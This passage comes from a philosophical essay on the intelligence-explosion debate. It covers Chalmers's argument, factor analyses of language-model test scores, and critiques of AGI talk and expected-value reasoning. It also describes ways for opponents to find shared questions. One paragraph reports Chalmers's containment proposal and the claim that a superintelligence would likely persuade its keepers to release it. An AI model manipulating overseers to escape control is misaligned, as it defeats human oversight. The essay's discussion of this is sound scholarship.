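Whatever the right time limit, we can learn little about an intelligence explosion from the game. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. The two researchers describe the test as a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. A system could do that and still be useless for designing a better AI, or it might design AI very well but be bad at small talk. Someone who wants to set aside the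 nature of mind when discussing a singularity has to pick behaviour that matters to Good's argument.

### The argument in three premises

Chalmers's version of the argument uses three levels of ability. By "AI" Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

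1. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

He calls the first premise, that machines will equal us, the equivalence premise. He calls the second the extension premise and the third the amplification premise.

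"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three waits, so it allows an extra century or so. Chalmers chose long periods on purpose. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Because the periods are so long, his conclusion could still be true after many forecasts have failed, but it is of little use to a government deciding what to do this decade.

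A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People may not want to build intelligent machines, or may stop others from building them, and the machines may not want successors. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, since that would make the argument nearly trivial. If people tried hard for centuries in good conditions and still could not build human-level AI, the first premise would be false.

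He considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

### Why there might be human-level AI

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is about copying the brain:

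1. The brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulated brain would be an AI.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI will exist before long.

A machine here is any complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its general patterns of behaviour. The second step relies on the claim that computers can simulate small physical processes, including all those in the brain, as closely as anyone likes.

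Lucas denied the first step of this argument, Dreyfus and Penrose the second, and Searle the third. Chalmers points out that his argument never requires the machine to be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he takes them to be mechanical, so engineers might build a device that uses them.

The second argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without planning or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to produce it much faster. A critic might reply that evolution needed a history too complex to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is hard to rule out because only intelligent beings can ask how they arose, and they would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. In his later reply to commentators, Chalmers treated this argument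 as secondary and relied mainly on emulation.

The emulation argument is better evidence that human-level AI is possible than that emulation will produce it. Chalmers also lists machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming as routes, and doubts only the last. If machine learning produces human-level AI first, brain emulation will not have been necessary.

### Going beyond human level

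Chalmers's case for the extension premise relies on extendible methods, his term for methods that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. Machine learning probably is, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

Past a certain point, making a brain emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. So although emulation is the route that best supports the first premise, it doesn't directly support the second. Chalmers answers that emulated brains would help people find another way to reach greater intelligence. Researchers could run the emulations on faster hardware, put them to work in large groups, modify them, or use them to study how thinking works. This is plausible, but the argument then needs a second invention after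 emulation.

The amplification premise is Good's argument with an explicit minimum size for each step. Each system creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed amount, and enough of these steps lead to superintelligence. The premise depends on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers considers the most crucial assumption.

The argument also depends on how we measure intelligence. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and each successor scores 10 per cent more than the last. A hundredfold increase then takes 49 generations. If we instead measure the same machines by the base-10 logarithm of that score, the first machine scores 2, each generation adds only about 0.04, and a hundredfold increase takes nearly 4,800 generations. Chalmers therefore requires a scale that fits our ordinary judgments well enough for a system at the top of it to deserve to be called superintelligent.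 A critic who thinks no such scale exists will reject the argument at this point.

### Defining intelligence by what a system does

Searle would object to the third step of the emulation argument that a copy of a brain might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, but he does not need to show it here because he stipulates for this argument that intelligence is wholly a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means physical outputs. A machine that produces far better designs, proofs and plans than any person therefore counts as superintelligent. He adds that such machines would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

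Dispositions include what a system would do in untried situations, so a program that had merely memorised the answers to one examination would not count as intelligent for passing it.

Nobody can refute a stipulation, but this one limits the conclusion to the claim that there will be systems with superintelligent outputs. Someone who accepts the argument on these terms and then looks forward to greater minds, or to deeper understanding of the universe, has gone back to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" without defending it.

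Chalmers also means something different from Turing when he sets the question aside. Turing thought "Can machines think?" had too little meaning to be worth discussing. Chalmers considers the question of machine consciousness meaningful and very hard, and returns to it at length after arguing that there may be a singularity.

### Removing intelligence from the argument

Some people doubt that "intelligence" refers to any single thing that machines could have more or less of. Chalmers offers them a version of the argument that does not use the word. It needs two capacities, which he labels G and H:

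- G is a self-amplifying capacity. Systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it, and people can already create a system with more of it than they have themselves.
- H is a capacity that we care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

If both exist, then absent defeaters G will explode and take H with it. The reasoning for G is short:

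1. Let G₀ be the human level of the capacity and G₁ the level of the first system that people create. Call the ratio G₁/G₀ by the Greek letter δ. It is greater than 1.
2. The first system has δ times as much of the capacity as people have, so it is at least δ times as good as people at creating systems with it.
3. People could create a system at level G₁, so the first system can create one at level δG₁ or higher.
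4. The same holds for each successor, so the nth system can reach at least δⁿG₀, which grows without limit.

Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of G. Suppose the best human programmers score 100 and build a system that scores 120, so δ is 1.2. That system can build one that scores 144, which can build one that scores about 173. At this rate, the twenty-sixth system scores more than a hundred times as high as the best human programmers.

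Let H be scientific ability, and suppose that it depends only weakly on programming ability, doubling each time programming ability rises tenfold. The twenty-sixth system is then only about four times as good at science as people are, but the eighty-fourth is a hundred times as good. The weak connection delays the explosion in science without preventing it. If scientific ability instead stopped at three times the human level, perhaps because better programs could not make up for missing observations, there would be an explosion in programming but only a modest improvement in science, however many generations followed.

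Chalmers loosens the required connection between G and H in two ways. It has to hold only for some type of machine that can keep producing more of its own type. And G can bring H indirectly, by bringing the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a brilliant programmer who knows no chemistry might write a program that is brilliant at chemistry.

He applies the second idea to happiness. Better designers may be no happier than worse ones, but they might be better at creating happy systems. This brings back the question about minds, because happiness in the ordinary sense is felt. A machine that produced cheerful sentences but felt nothing would not be happy. The G and H version therefore leaves consciousness out only where H is a matter of behaviour, such as doing science, making weapons or winning a war.

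### Assumptions about minds that remain

Even a purely behavioural argument depends on the assumption that some machine could reproduce the behaviour. Chalmers concedes that this assumption might fail under a strong form of Cartesian dualism, in which the mind is not physical but still affects what the brain does. A simulation of the neurons alone would then leave out one of the causes of a person's behaviour, and would sooner or later behave differently. Perhaps engineers could emulate or create the nonphysical part too, but this is not obvious. If they could not, human-level AI might be impossible.

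Chalmers is a different sort of dualist. He thinks that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way that nobody could emulate. He allows that people know too little about the brain to rule this out.

This concession does little to weaken his position at present. A dualist of the strong sort must say which behaviour depends on the nonphysical mind, and each task that an ordinary computer comes to perform as well as a person leaves less behaviour that could depend on it. The same applies to Seth's suggestion that some forms of intelligence may need consciousness. Both are claims about what machines will fail to do, so observation can count against them.

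Defining intelligence by behaviour also leaves open a dispute about reason, because the two sides give different answers about how very intelligent machines would behave. David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could have any values at all. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be moral. Chalmers points out that if Kant was right, and if intelligence correlates with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a morality explosion. It would then be harder to fix the values of later machines, since the machines might reject them as irrational, but people would also have less to fear. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain.

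### Whether abilities rise together in machines

The G and H version also requires H to rise with G in machines. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human scores. Chalmers warned that this correlation between abilities might not hold in artificial systems.

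So far it has carried over rather well. Krakauer treated language models as if they were people sitting a set of tests. Among nineteen models scored on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten tests. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, summarised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), put the figure at 65.6 per cent.

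The connection may be weakening. Krakauer found that, on a set of four tests, the general factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, and he calls results from such small samples provisional. He also found almost no correlation, 0.04, between scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge. This seems to weaken an argument that uses programming as G, but the low correlation may reflect the test more than the models if most models scored near the top of it, because their scores would then hardly vary.

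A more basic problem with using these figures on either side is that a strong correlation between test scores can arise even if skill at programming does nothing for skill at science. Companies try to make each new model better at everything, and they train their models on much the same text, so early models are bad at most tests and later ones are good at most. Chalmers's argument depends on what happens when machines do the designing. A more direct test would be to improve a model's programming alone and see whether it also gets better at science, or at building systems that do science. For now, it seems reasonable to expect some connection between abilities as close as programming and science, but unsafe to assume one between programming and, say, wisdom or keeping the peace.

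### Where consciousness comes back

Chalmers recommends building the first human-level systems inside virtual worlds, where people can study them before giving them any access to ours. Consciousness doesn't affect whether this precaution works, because a superintelligence that could talk to its keepers would probably persuade them to let it out even if it felt nothing. But if the keepers dislike what they find, what they may ethically do depends heavily on whether the systems are conscious. Chalmers writes that switching off a whole simulation of conscious systems would be a form of genocide. He suggests slowing it down instead, to give people time to think.

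Anyone considering uploading their mind to a computer would want to know whether the upload would be conscious. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze the brain, scan it layer by layer and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would replace the neurons one at a time while the person stayed awake. Chalmers thinks the upload would be conscious and relies on the functionalists' argument about replacing neurons with chips, though he grants in his later reply that such reasons are not conclusive.

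He also predicts that once people have friends and relatives who have partly artificial brains and behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. This is probably right as a prediction about opinion, but a biological naturalist could accept it and still say that everyone was mistaken.

Even if functionalists had won the argument about consciousness, a person considering an upload would still have to ask whether the upload would be them. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed and produces a conscious digital copy. It seems natural to say that the man with the brain is Dave and the copy is somebody else. If so, it is hard to see why the copy would be Dave just because the scan destroyed his brain. But suppose instead that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with digital parts each month for a hundred months. It doesn't seem right to say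 that Dave died at any point, yet he ends up entirely digital.

Chalmers cannot decide between these arguments. He would hesitate before a destructive upload but would happily undergo a gradual one. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that someone would survive a teleporter that rebuilt the body from new matter, and 31 per cent said the person would die. Some people already face a version of this choice. Anyone who pays to have their brain frozen after death has to leave instructions about whether future technicians should revive it or upload it.

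The largest question is whether a world run by machines would contain any experience. Chalmers sees four possible places for humans in such a world. People might live apart from the machines or among them as inferiors, and in either case human experience would continue, whether or not the machines were conscious. They might join the machines by uploading and enhancing themselves, and then the answer would depend on whether uploads are conscious. Or they might die out, and then only any surviving animals and perhaps the machines would have experience.

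Chalmers says that replacing all humans would plausibly be bad from our own point of view, but that there is a case for calling it good overall if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. The behavioural definition of intelligence, though harmless in a forecast, can decide this ethical question by accident. If intelligence means only output, then on that view of value a universe of unconscious machines would be better than the present one, although nobody in it would enjoy or suffer anything. Someone who thinks that only experience has value would say that such a universe would be worthless.

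### Which decisions need an answer

| Decision | Does it depend on whether machines are conscious? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to monitor or slow the automation of AI research | No | What the machines can do, and how fast they improve |
| Whether to guard against machines that pass as people | No | Whether people can tell the difference |
| Whether to test new systems in isolation | Not for human safety, but conscious systems might suffer from it | Whether the systems could get out |
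| Whether to delete a system or run it in conditions that would distress a person | Yes | How much its welfare counts against human interests |
| Whether to create large numbers of "happy" machines | Yes | Whether creating happy beings is good in itself |
| Whether to upload, or to leave instructions for uploading a frozen brain | Yes | Whether the upload would be the same person |
| Whether to let machines replace humanity | Yes, for anyone who thinks that value requires experience | Whether human survival matters for its own sake |

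Some of the choices in the lower half of the table can wait. People can slow a simulation or leave a brain frozen until they know more about consciousness. But replacing humanity would be irreversible, so anyone who thinks a world without experience would be worthless has a strong reason to oppose it while the question of machine consciousness is open.

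## The view that the debate is badly posed or takes attention from better questions

Some critics object more to the debate about a singularity than to the prediction itself. They argue that the word "intelligence" is a poor basis for a forecast, that speculation leads people to treat guesses as facts, or that the time would be better spent on more urgent dangers. Answering one of these objections does not answer the others.

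### Value judgements inside "intelligence"

Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body and also implies that its condition is good. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that anyone who defines intelligence, in people or machines, has to decide which abilities are worth having.

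OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Raising your own children is unpaid, so a machine's skill at it would hardly count. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider such choices about what to count errors, but they want people to make them openly, because someone with other values could reasonably choose differently and because the choice affects which machines companies build.

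Some of these choices change what a singularity would be. Many writers treat intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goals a system has, so Bostrom's imagined machine that turns the world into paperclips could be superintelligent. But someone could also count the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence. On that definition, the paperclip machine would be rather stupid, and an intelligence explosion would have to include better judgement about goals.

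Another choice is whether to compare machines with individuals or with groups. Good compared his machine with any one person, however clever. But no single person designs a modern computer chip, and Bostrom suggested that the comparison should include the combined ability of firms, or even of all humanity. A machine might be better at designing machines than any single engineer but worse than the industry that built it. If so, Good's third step fails, at least until enough copies of the machine exist to replace the industry.

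A debate can go on for a long time without progress when nobody settles such questions. Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, collected essays by both advocates and sceptics. They complain that supporters of the singularity ignore much of human intelligence, including curiosity, joy, wisdom and humour. But someone can predict that machines will design better machines without predicting that they will have a sense of humour. The editors said they could conclude only that there are a variety of well-argued positions.

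Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who doubted there would be a singularity, worried that any measure of intelligence people devised would be too human-centred and would distort what it measured. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could fairly ask which people he means. Still, a rapid improvement in the ability to design AI systems would affect even people who place no value on that ability. The objection is therefore weak against a forecast about a named ability, such as Chalmers's example of programming, but strong against forecasts about "intelligence" in general and against anyone who presents a definition of it as purely technical.

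### AGI as the goal of research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and ask researchers to give up AGI as the field's guiding aim. They think the goal makes several existing problems worse:

- People who use the same term assume that they agree about what they want.
- If nobody says in advance what would count as AGI, almost any good test score can pass for progress towards it, and no result can count against it.
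- Builders of a system that is supposed to do everything can put off deciding what it is for.
- Money and prestige can attract researchers to a goal that has little scientific or social merit.
- The work needs so much computing power that a few large companies set the direction, while other disciplines and most of the people affected have little say.

Their example of an economic definition comes from an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under that agreement, according to reporting from December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is very different from the charter's, and even more different from what Good had in mind.

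They recommend many specific goals instead of one general one, and want more kinds of people to help choose them. They admit they can't rule out that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, but they argue that the word now carries so much cultural weight that careful definitions will not stop the hype.

This is good advice about what to aim for, but it doesn't help anyone predict what will happen. If university researchers abandoned AGI, several companies would still pursue it, and everyone else would still need to know what might happen if they succeeded. Someone who fears an intelligence explosion could even be glad to see researchers drop the goal. The recommendation to be specific also helps the singularity debate. "Will AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors by 2030?" is a better question than "Is AGI near?" because people can agree beforehand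 on what would count as a yes.

### From "if" to "then"

Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement for a habit that is also common in writing about the singularity. One of his examples is the claim that research could end ageing:

1. Someone starts with a reasonable conditional. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality was like murder.
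2. The second half of the sentence is so serious that it seems to need attention now.
3. The speaker discusses the second half without showing that the first half is likely.
4. The conditional becomes a demand. Anyone who doubts that research can end ageing soon enough to matter is now complicit in murder, and everybody ought to support the research.

Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional." He thinks it wastes scarce ethical concern on remote possibilities when existing technologies need attention. For example, while ethicists discussed thought-controlled machines, doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to treat tremors and depression, with disturbing effects on mood.

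Nordmann complained that popular graphs of accelerating technology make conditional forecasts look certain. He cited the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. According to the minutes, these devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, and at a similar rate of progress they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, held for decades partly because the industry used it as a plan. Other technologies do not necessarily follow a similar law, although Kurzweil tends to suggest in his forecasts that they all do.

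Nordmann also criticised a passage about human-level AI that Bostrom published in 2006. Its argument runs:

1. Assuming that AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite.
2. So any picture of 2050 without human-level AI depends on a big assumption that could well be false.
3. So it is important to consider the possibility that people will build intelligent machines within fifty years.

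Nordmann thought Bostrom had reversed the burden of proof. He compared Bostrom's argument to that of creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution and, when biologists cannot give it, ask schools to treat creationism as an equally good theory.

This criticism is only partly right. Being unable to rule something out doesn't establish how likely it is. The probability could be one in two or one in a billion. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, and anyone who plans for 2050 has to assume something about AI.

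Nordmann contrasts such arguments with the debate about global warming. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within decades" is also a conditional, but it did not start a debate about the ethics of underwater life. People investigated the "if" by asking whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and what could stop it.

Arguments for a singularity had little evidence of this kind when Nordmann wrote, but they have more now. Naam and METR are arguing about the present when they disagree over whether AI research is already speeding up. Nordmann also suggested that scenarios deserve examination if they help justify research that somebody is currently funding. OpenAI's charter makes AGI the company's mission, so the prospect of AGI now passes his test. He would still want people to ask why they should accept this promise and what problem it would solve before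 they ask what life will be like afterwards.

He does not object to far-fetched scenarios that nobody has to believe. Descartes imagined an evil demon to find out what he could know, and the puzzle about whether Dave survives uploading works in the same way. An opinion piece that the Oxford Martin School published similarly argues that we can learn theory from idealised technologies but cannot base practical recommendations on them. This is too strict, because some precautions, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated, are useful under many assumptions about the technology. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

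### Possibility, prediction and faith

Nordmann distinguishes what the laws of nature allow from what people can build. In *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (Oxford University Press, 2016), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden said that AI could "in principle, probably" surpass human intelligence, because there is nothing magical about the mind or brain. Someone can agree with her and still doubt that anyone will build such an AI, or that anyone can say when.

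Long-range predictions about AI deserve this doubt whether they are optimistic or skeptical. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine how reliable such predictions are, using five cases that include Kurzweil's forecasts as well as Dreyfus's criticism of AI and Searle's Chinese Room.

In 2012 Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors made the harsher charge that believers in the singularity rely on faith. They compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity because both are enormously important events that believers have not seen and that are far away in time. They argued that a rationalist would want proof and an empiricist would want strong evidence, and that believers in the singularity have neither. They did not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

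This is a fair criticism of people who announce a date with confidence. It does not apply to someone who gives the singularity a 10 per cent chance and wants to discuss it, since that person doesn't claim to know it will happen. Bringsjord and his co-authors also pointed out that Chalmers's first premise is not certain, but Chalmers never said it was. Vinge replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

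Vinge answered critics' complaint that nobody had explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. He suggested imagining a machine that passes a demanding version of Turing's test, then running it much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected real superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed. It still gives the two sides something definite to look for, which the comparison with miracles does not. Researchers can keep testing what AI systems do and change their minds based on the results.

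### More urgent dangers

Other critics think different subjects matter more. Chalmers reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott, in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), considered environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war a more important subject, and that Dennett thought the same about our dependence on the internet. In a list that Logan and Braga reprint, a machine-learning specialist tells readers to stop worrying about superintelligence because there are already enough real dangers, from evil people to biased software.

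Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples of such dangers in their 2025 paper. Image-recognition systems from several large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after people first identified it. Organisations use software to predict who will commit crimes or do well in a job, often without adequate evidence that it works. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also make a political version of the priority objection, arguing that talk of AGI lets interested parties promise a utopia or threaten a disaster, either of which can support a request for more power and money. If so, the debate can strengthen the companies that critics want to restrain, as well as use up time.

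The economist Robin Hanson argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant because intelligence is growing anyway. He cited the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade and the development of culture. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timing. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

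Chalmers replied to McDermott and Dennett that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. He wrote that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He admitted that this thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of it.

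This is a convincing case for having a hundred people work on the question, but it gives little guidance on whether to add a ten-thousandth. A critic can accept it and still argue that the next researcher, or the next hour of a parliament's time, would do more good elsewhere. Legislators' attention is much scarcer than philosophers', and newspapers have limited front-page space. The argument that nobody can judge the value of the work in advance also weakens with time, since people who have studied a question for decades should be able to show what they have learned.

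The subjects do not always compete, though. A rule requiring companies to disclose failures of their AI systems would help both people who worry about biased software and people who worry about an intelligence explosion.

### High stakes and small probabilities

Chalmers's argument depends on how much is at stake, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a hundred researchers cost $200,000 each a year, or $2 billion over a century. Suppose also that a singularity has a 1 per cent chance of happening in that time and would have a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and that the researchers' work would reduce this danger by one part in a thousand. Their work would then have a one in a million chance of saving about 8 billion people. On average, it would save 8,000 lives at $250,000 each. American regulators often accept safety rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved, so the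 money would be well spent.

The result depends heavily on how much the work helps. If it reduced the danger by only one part in 100,000, each life saved would cost $25 million and the case for the work would look weak.

A familiar objection is that arguments of this kind can justify anything. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives. You don't believe him, but you can't be completely certain that he is lying. If a trillion lives isn't enough to outweigh your doubt, he can promise more. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Some writers on the singularity come close to it when they count everyone who might ever live. Almost any project could claim a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving the people of the future. If there could be 10³⁰ of them, that chance has an expected value of ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive.

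The case for the hundred researchers does not need these numbers, because it includes only people alive today. People also ordinarily act on probabilities like the ones it uses. Drivers fasten their seat belts for a ten-mile journey, although the chance of dying on it is well below one in a million. Evidence can change a 1 per cent estimate, but nobody knows how to tell one chance in 10²⁰ from one in 10²⁵. With probabilities that small, nobody can even tell whether discussing superintelligence is more likely to prevent a disaster or to cause one, perhaps by encouraging companies to race.

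But "if there is even a 1 per cent chance" is still conditional, and Nordmann would be right to ask what supports the 1 per cent figure. The size of a disaster is no evidence that it will happen, so Chalmers has to rely on his three premises. A critic who thinks one of them is almost certainly false can reject the figure. The argument from high stakes also weakens as the drawbacks of the proposed action grow. Even if it justifies paying a hundred salaries, it does not justify a ban on AI research, whose drawbacks would be large and certain.

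### Who gains from belief and from doubt

Critics of AI companies suspect that excitement about AGI serves the companies' interests, but doubt can too. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, a 2018 article that Logan and Braga reprint, Seth Baum warned that companies could promote scepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation, much as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the harm of smoking. He thought most scepticism at the time was honest.

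Baum and Blili-Hamelin could both be right, because a company might tell investors that superintelligence is close and tell legislators that it is too remote to regulate. Knowing who gains from a claim is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Which debates survive

Only an extreme version of the priority objection would rule out all debate. Its defender would have to show that a singularity is so unlikely, or thinking about it so useless, that not even a hundred people should think about it. That would require estimating the probability of a singularity and the value of preparing for it, which means joining the debate.

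The other objections rule out particular ways of arguing. A panel on whether "the singularity" will come by 2045 and make us immortal would probably be open to all of them. Nobody would have said what was going to improve, the speakers would move quickly from whether it would happen to what it would be like, and the audience could have spent the evening on something more urgent. A committee would do much better if it asked whether AI systems were taking over the work of developing their successors and whether a regulator would notice, because it would have named an ability and could look for evidence about the present. Critics could still object that the committee was spending too long on the question.

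## The view that opponents should look for the question that divides them

People who expect a singularity and people who think the idea is nonsense could both sit on that committee and learn from its answer. Some researchers think the whole debate should work this way. In their view, opponents need to find a question whose answer would change both their minds or, failing that, a policy that each can support for different reasons. They don't have to agree about what a mind is.

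### Finding a question in common

Double crux is a technique for conversations between people who disagree. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, developed it in the 2010s. It works like this:

1. Two people choose a claim that one accepts and the other rejects.
2. Each lists their own cruxes for that claim, stated as beliefs.
3. They compare notes until they find a crux they share. One thinks it is true, the other thinks it is false, and each would switch sides on the original claim if they switched sides on this one.
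4. They restate the shared crux precisely enough to check it, and then argue about that or go and find out.

Suppose Mina thinks governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion within ten years, and Paul thinks this would waste their time. Mina thinks so because she expects AI systems to start choosing good research questions without help, and Paul admits he would worry too if he expected that. They now have a double crux and can look at experiments that test whether AI systems can do this. But if Paul instead thinks slow laboratory work would hold up progress however good the machines' ideas were, the experiments won't change his mind, and they have to keep looking for a double crux.

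Opponents can also use conditional forecasts to look for the question that divides them. Each person estimates the chance of the large event, the chance of a "yes" to some nearer question, and the chance of the large event after a yes and after a no. The first estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the chances of yes and no.

Suppose Mina and Paul agree that an intelligence explosion by 2050 has a 30 per cent chance if AI systems can choose good research questions by 2030, and a 2 per cent chance if they can't. Mina thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will be able to, so her estimate today is 24.4 per cent. Paul thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, so his is 3.4 per cent. Their estimates are 21 percentage points apart today, but in 2030 they will agree on either 30 or 2 per cent, depending on whether AI systems can choose good research questions by then.

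Now suppose they both think a yes is as likely as a no, but they would interpret the answer differently. Mina would go to 30 per cent after a yes and 10 after a no, while Paul would go to 3 and 1. Today they are 18 points apart. A yes would put them 27 points apart and a no would put them 9 apart, which averages 18 again. Each would learn something from the answer, but they cannot expect it to bring them closer. In general, if two people agree about how likely each answer is, no question can reduce the expected gap between them.

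A single probability can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two others, and three sides you haven't seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. CSET favours methods that keep both figures, because uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Someone who puts the risk at anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent might learn a great deal from evidence that narrowed the range to between 15 and 25, but a single-number forecast would show almost no change.

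### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people often agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. One person may want to protect a rare bird because it is beautiful, another because it eats insects that damage crops, and a third because he believes God made it. All three can vote for the same nature reserve.

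In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI governance, applied the idea to the split in AI policy between people who worry about harm from present systems and people who worry about far more capable future ones. They argued that the two groups could work together on policies they both want without first deciding whose worry matters more. The rule about disclosing failures of AI systems would be a good candidate.

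These agreements can break down when people who support a policy for different reasons have to decide how to carry it out. Two people may both support audits of AI companies, one to catch biased software and the other to catch systems that could escape human control. They will disagree about what the auditors should look for first, and probably about what should happen when a company fails an audit.

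### Fogelin's objection

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that in some disagreements people lack the shared beliefs and preferences that such methods require. In an ordinary argument people share many of these, which they use to settle the point in dispute. For example, two people who disagree about when a train leaves can check the timetable because they both trust it. Giving reasons becomes less effective as people lose this shared background.

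Fogelin thought that deep disagreements come from a clash between framework propositions, the basic commitments that people normally don't question while they argue about other things. In the abortion debate, one of his examples, people can agree on all the biology and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus. Each side's reasons have little force for someone who rejects its framework, even if nobody is biased or careless. He concluded that argument cannot resolve such disagreements, although other kinds of persuasion may still change people's minds.

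If Fogelin was right, Searle and a functionalist would never get past the third step of a double crux, because no behaviour would count for Searle as evidence that a program understands. Fogelin's argument is a much weaker objection to incompletely theorised agreements, which do not require anyone to resolve the deeper disagreement. It also doesn't show which disagreements are deep, since people who argue for years may never have found the right question. The best way to tell is to look at what happened when people tried to find it.

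### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both thought machines could reproduce everything about minds, so they could skip the dispute about consciousness.

Yudkowsky and Hanson soon found that the question dividing them was whether an intelligence explosion would be local. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself might improve so fast that a single project would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, because they would trade and copy one another's discoveries. He pointed to farming and industry, which had each made the economy grow much faster without putting one small group in charge of everything.

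The underlying disagreement was about evidence. Hanson trusted general theories that economists had already tested on other kinds of growth. Yudkowsky thought a mind that redesigns itself has no close precedent, so he reasoned about how the process would work internally.

The exchange identified the disputed premise well, but it produced few claims that anyone could check soon. People can watch whether one developer pulls far ahead of the rest, but a close race today would not refute Yudkowsky, because his claim is about the time when machines do the research. The two men also did not reach agreement, although both had written about Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people with the same starting assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing.

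### The 2012 symposium on Chalmers

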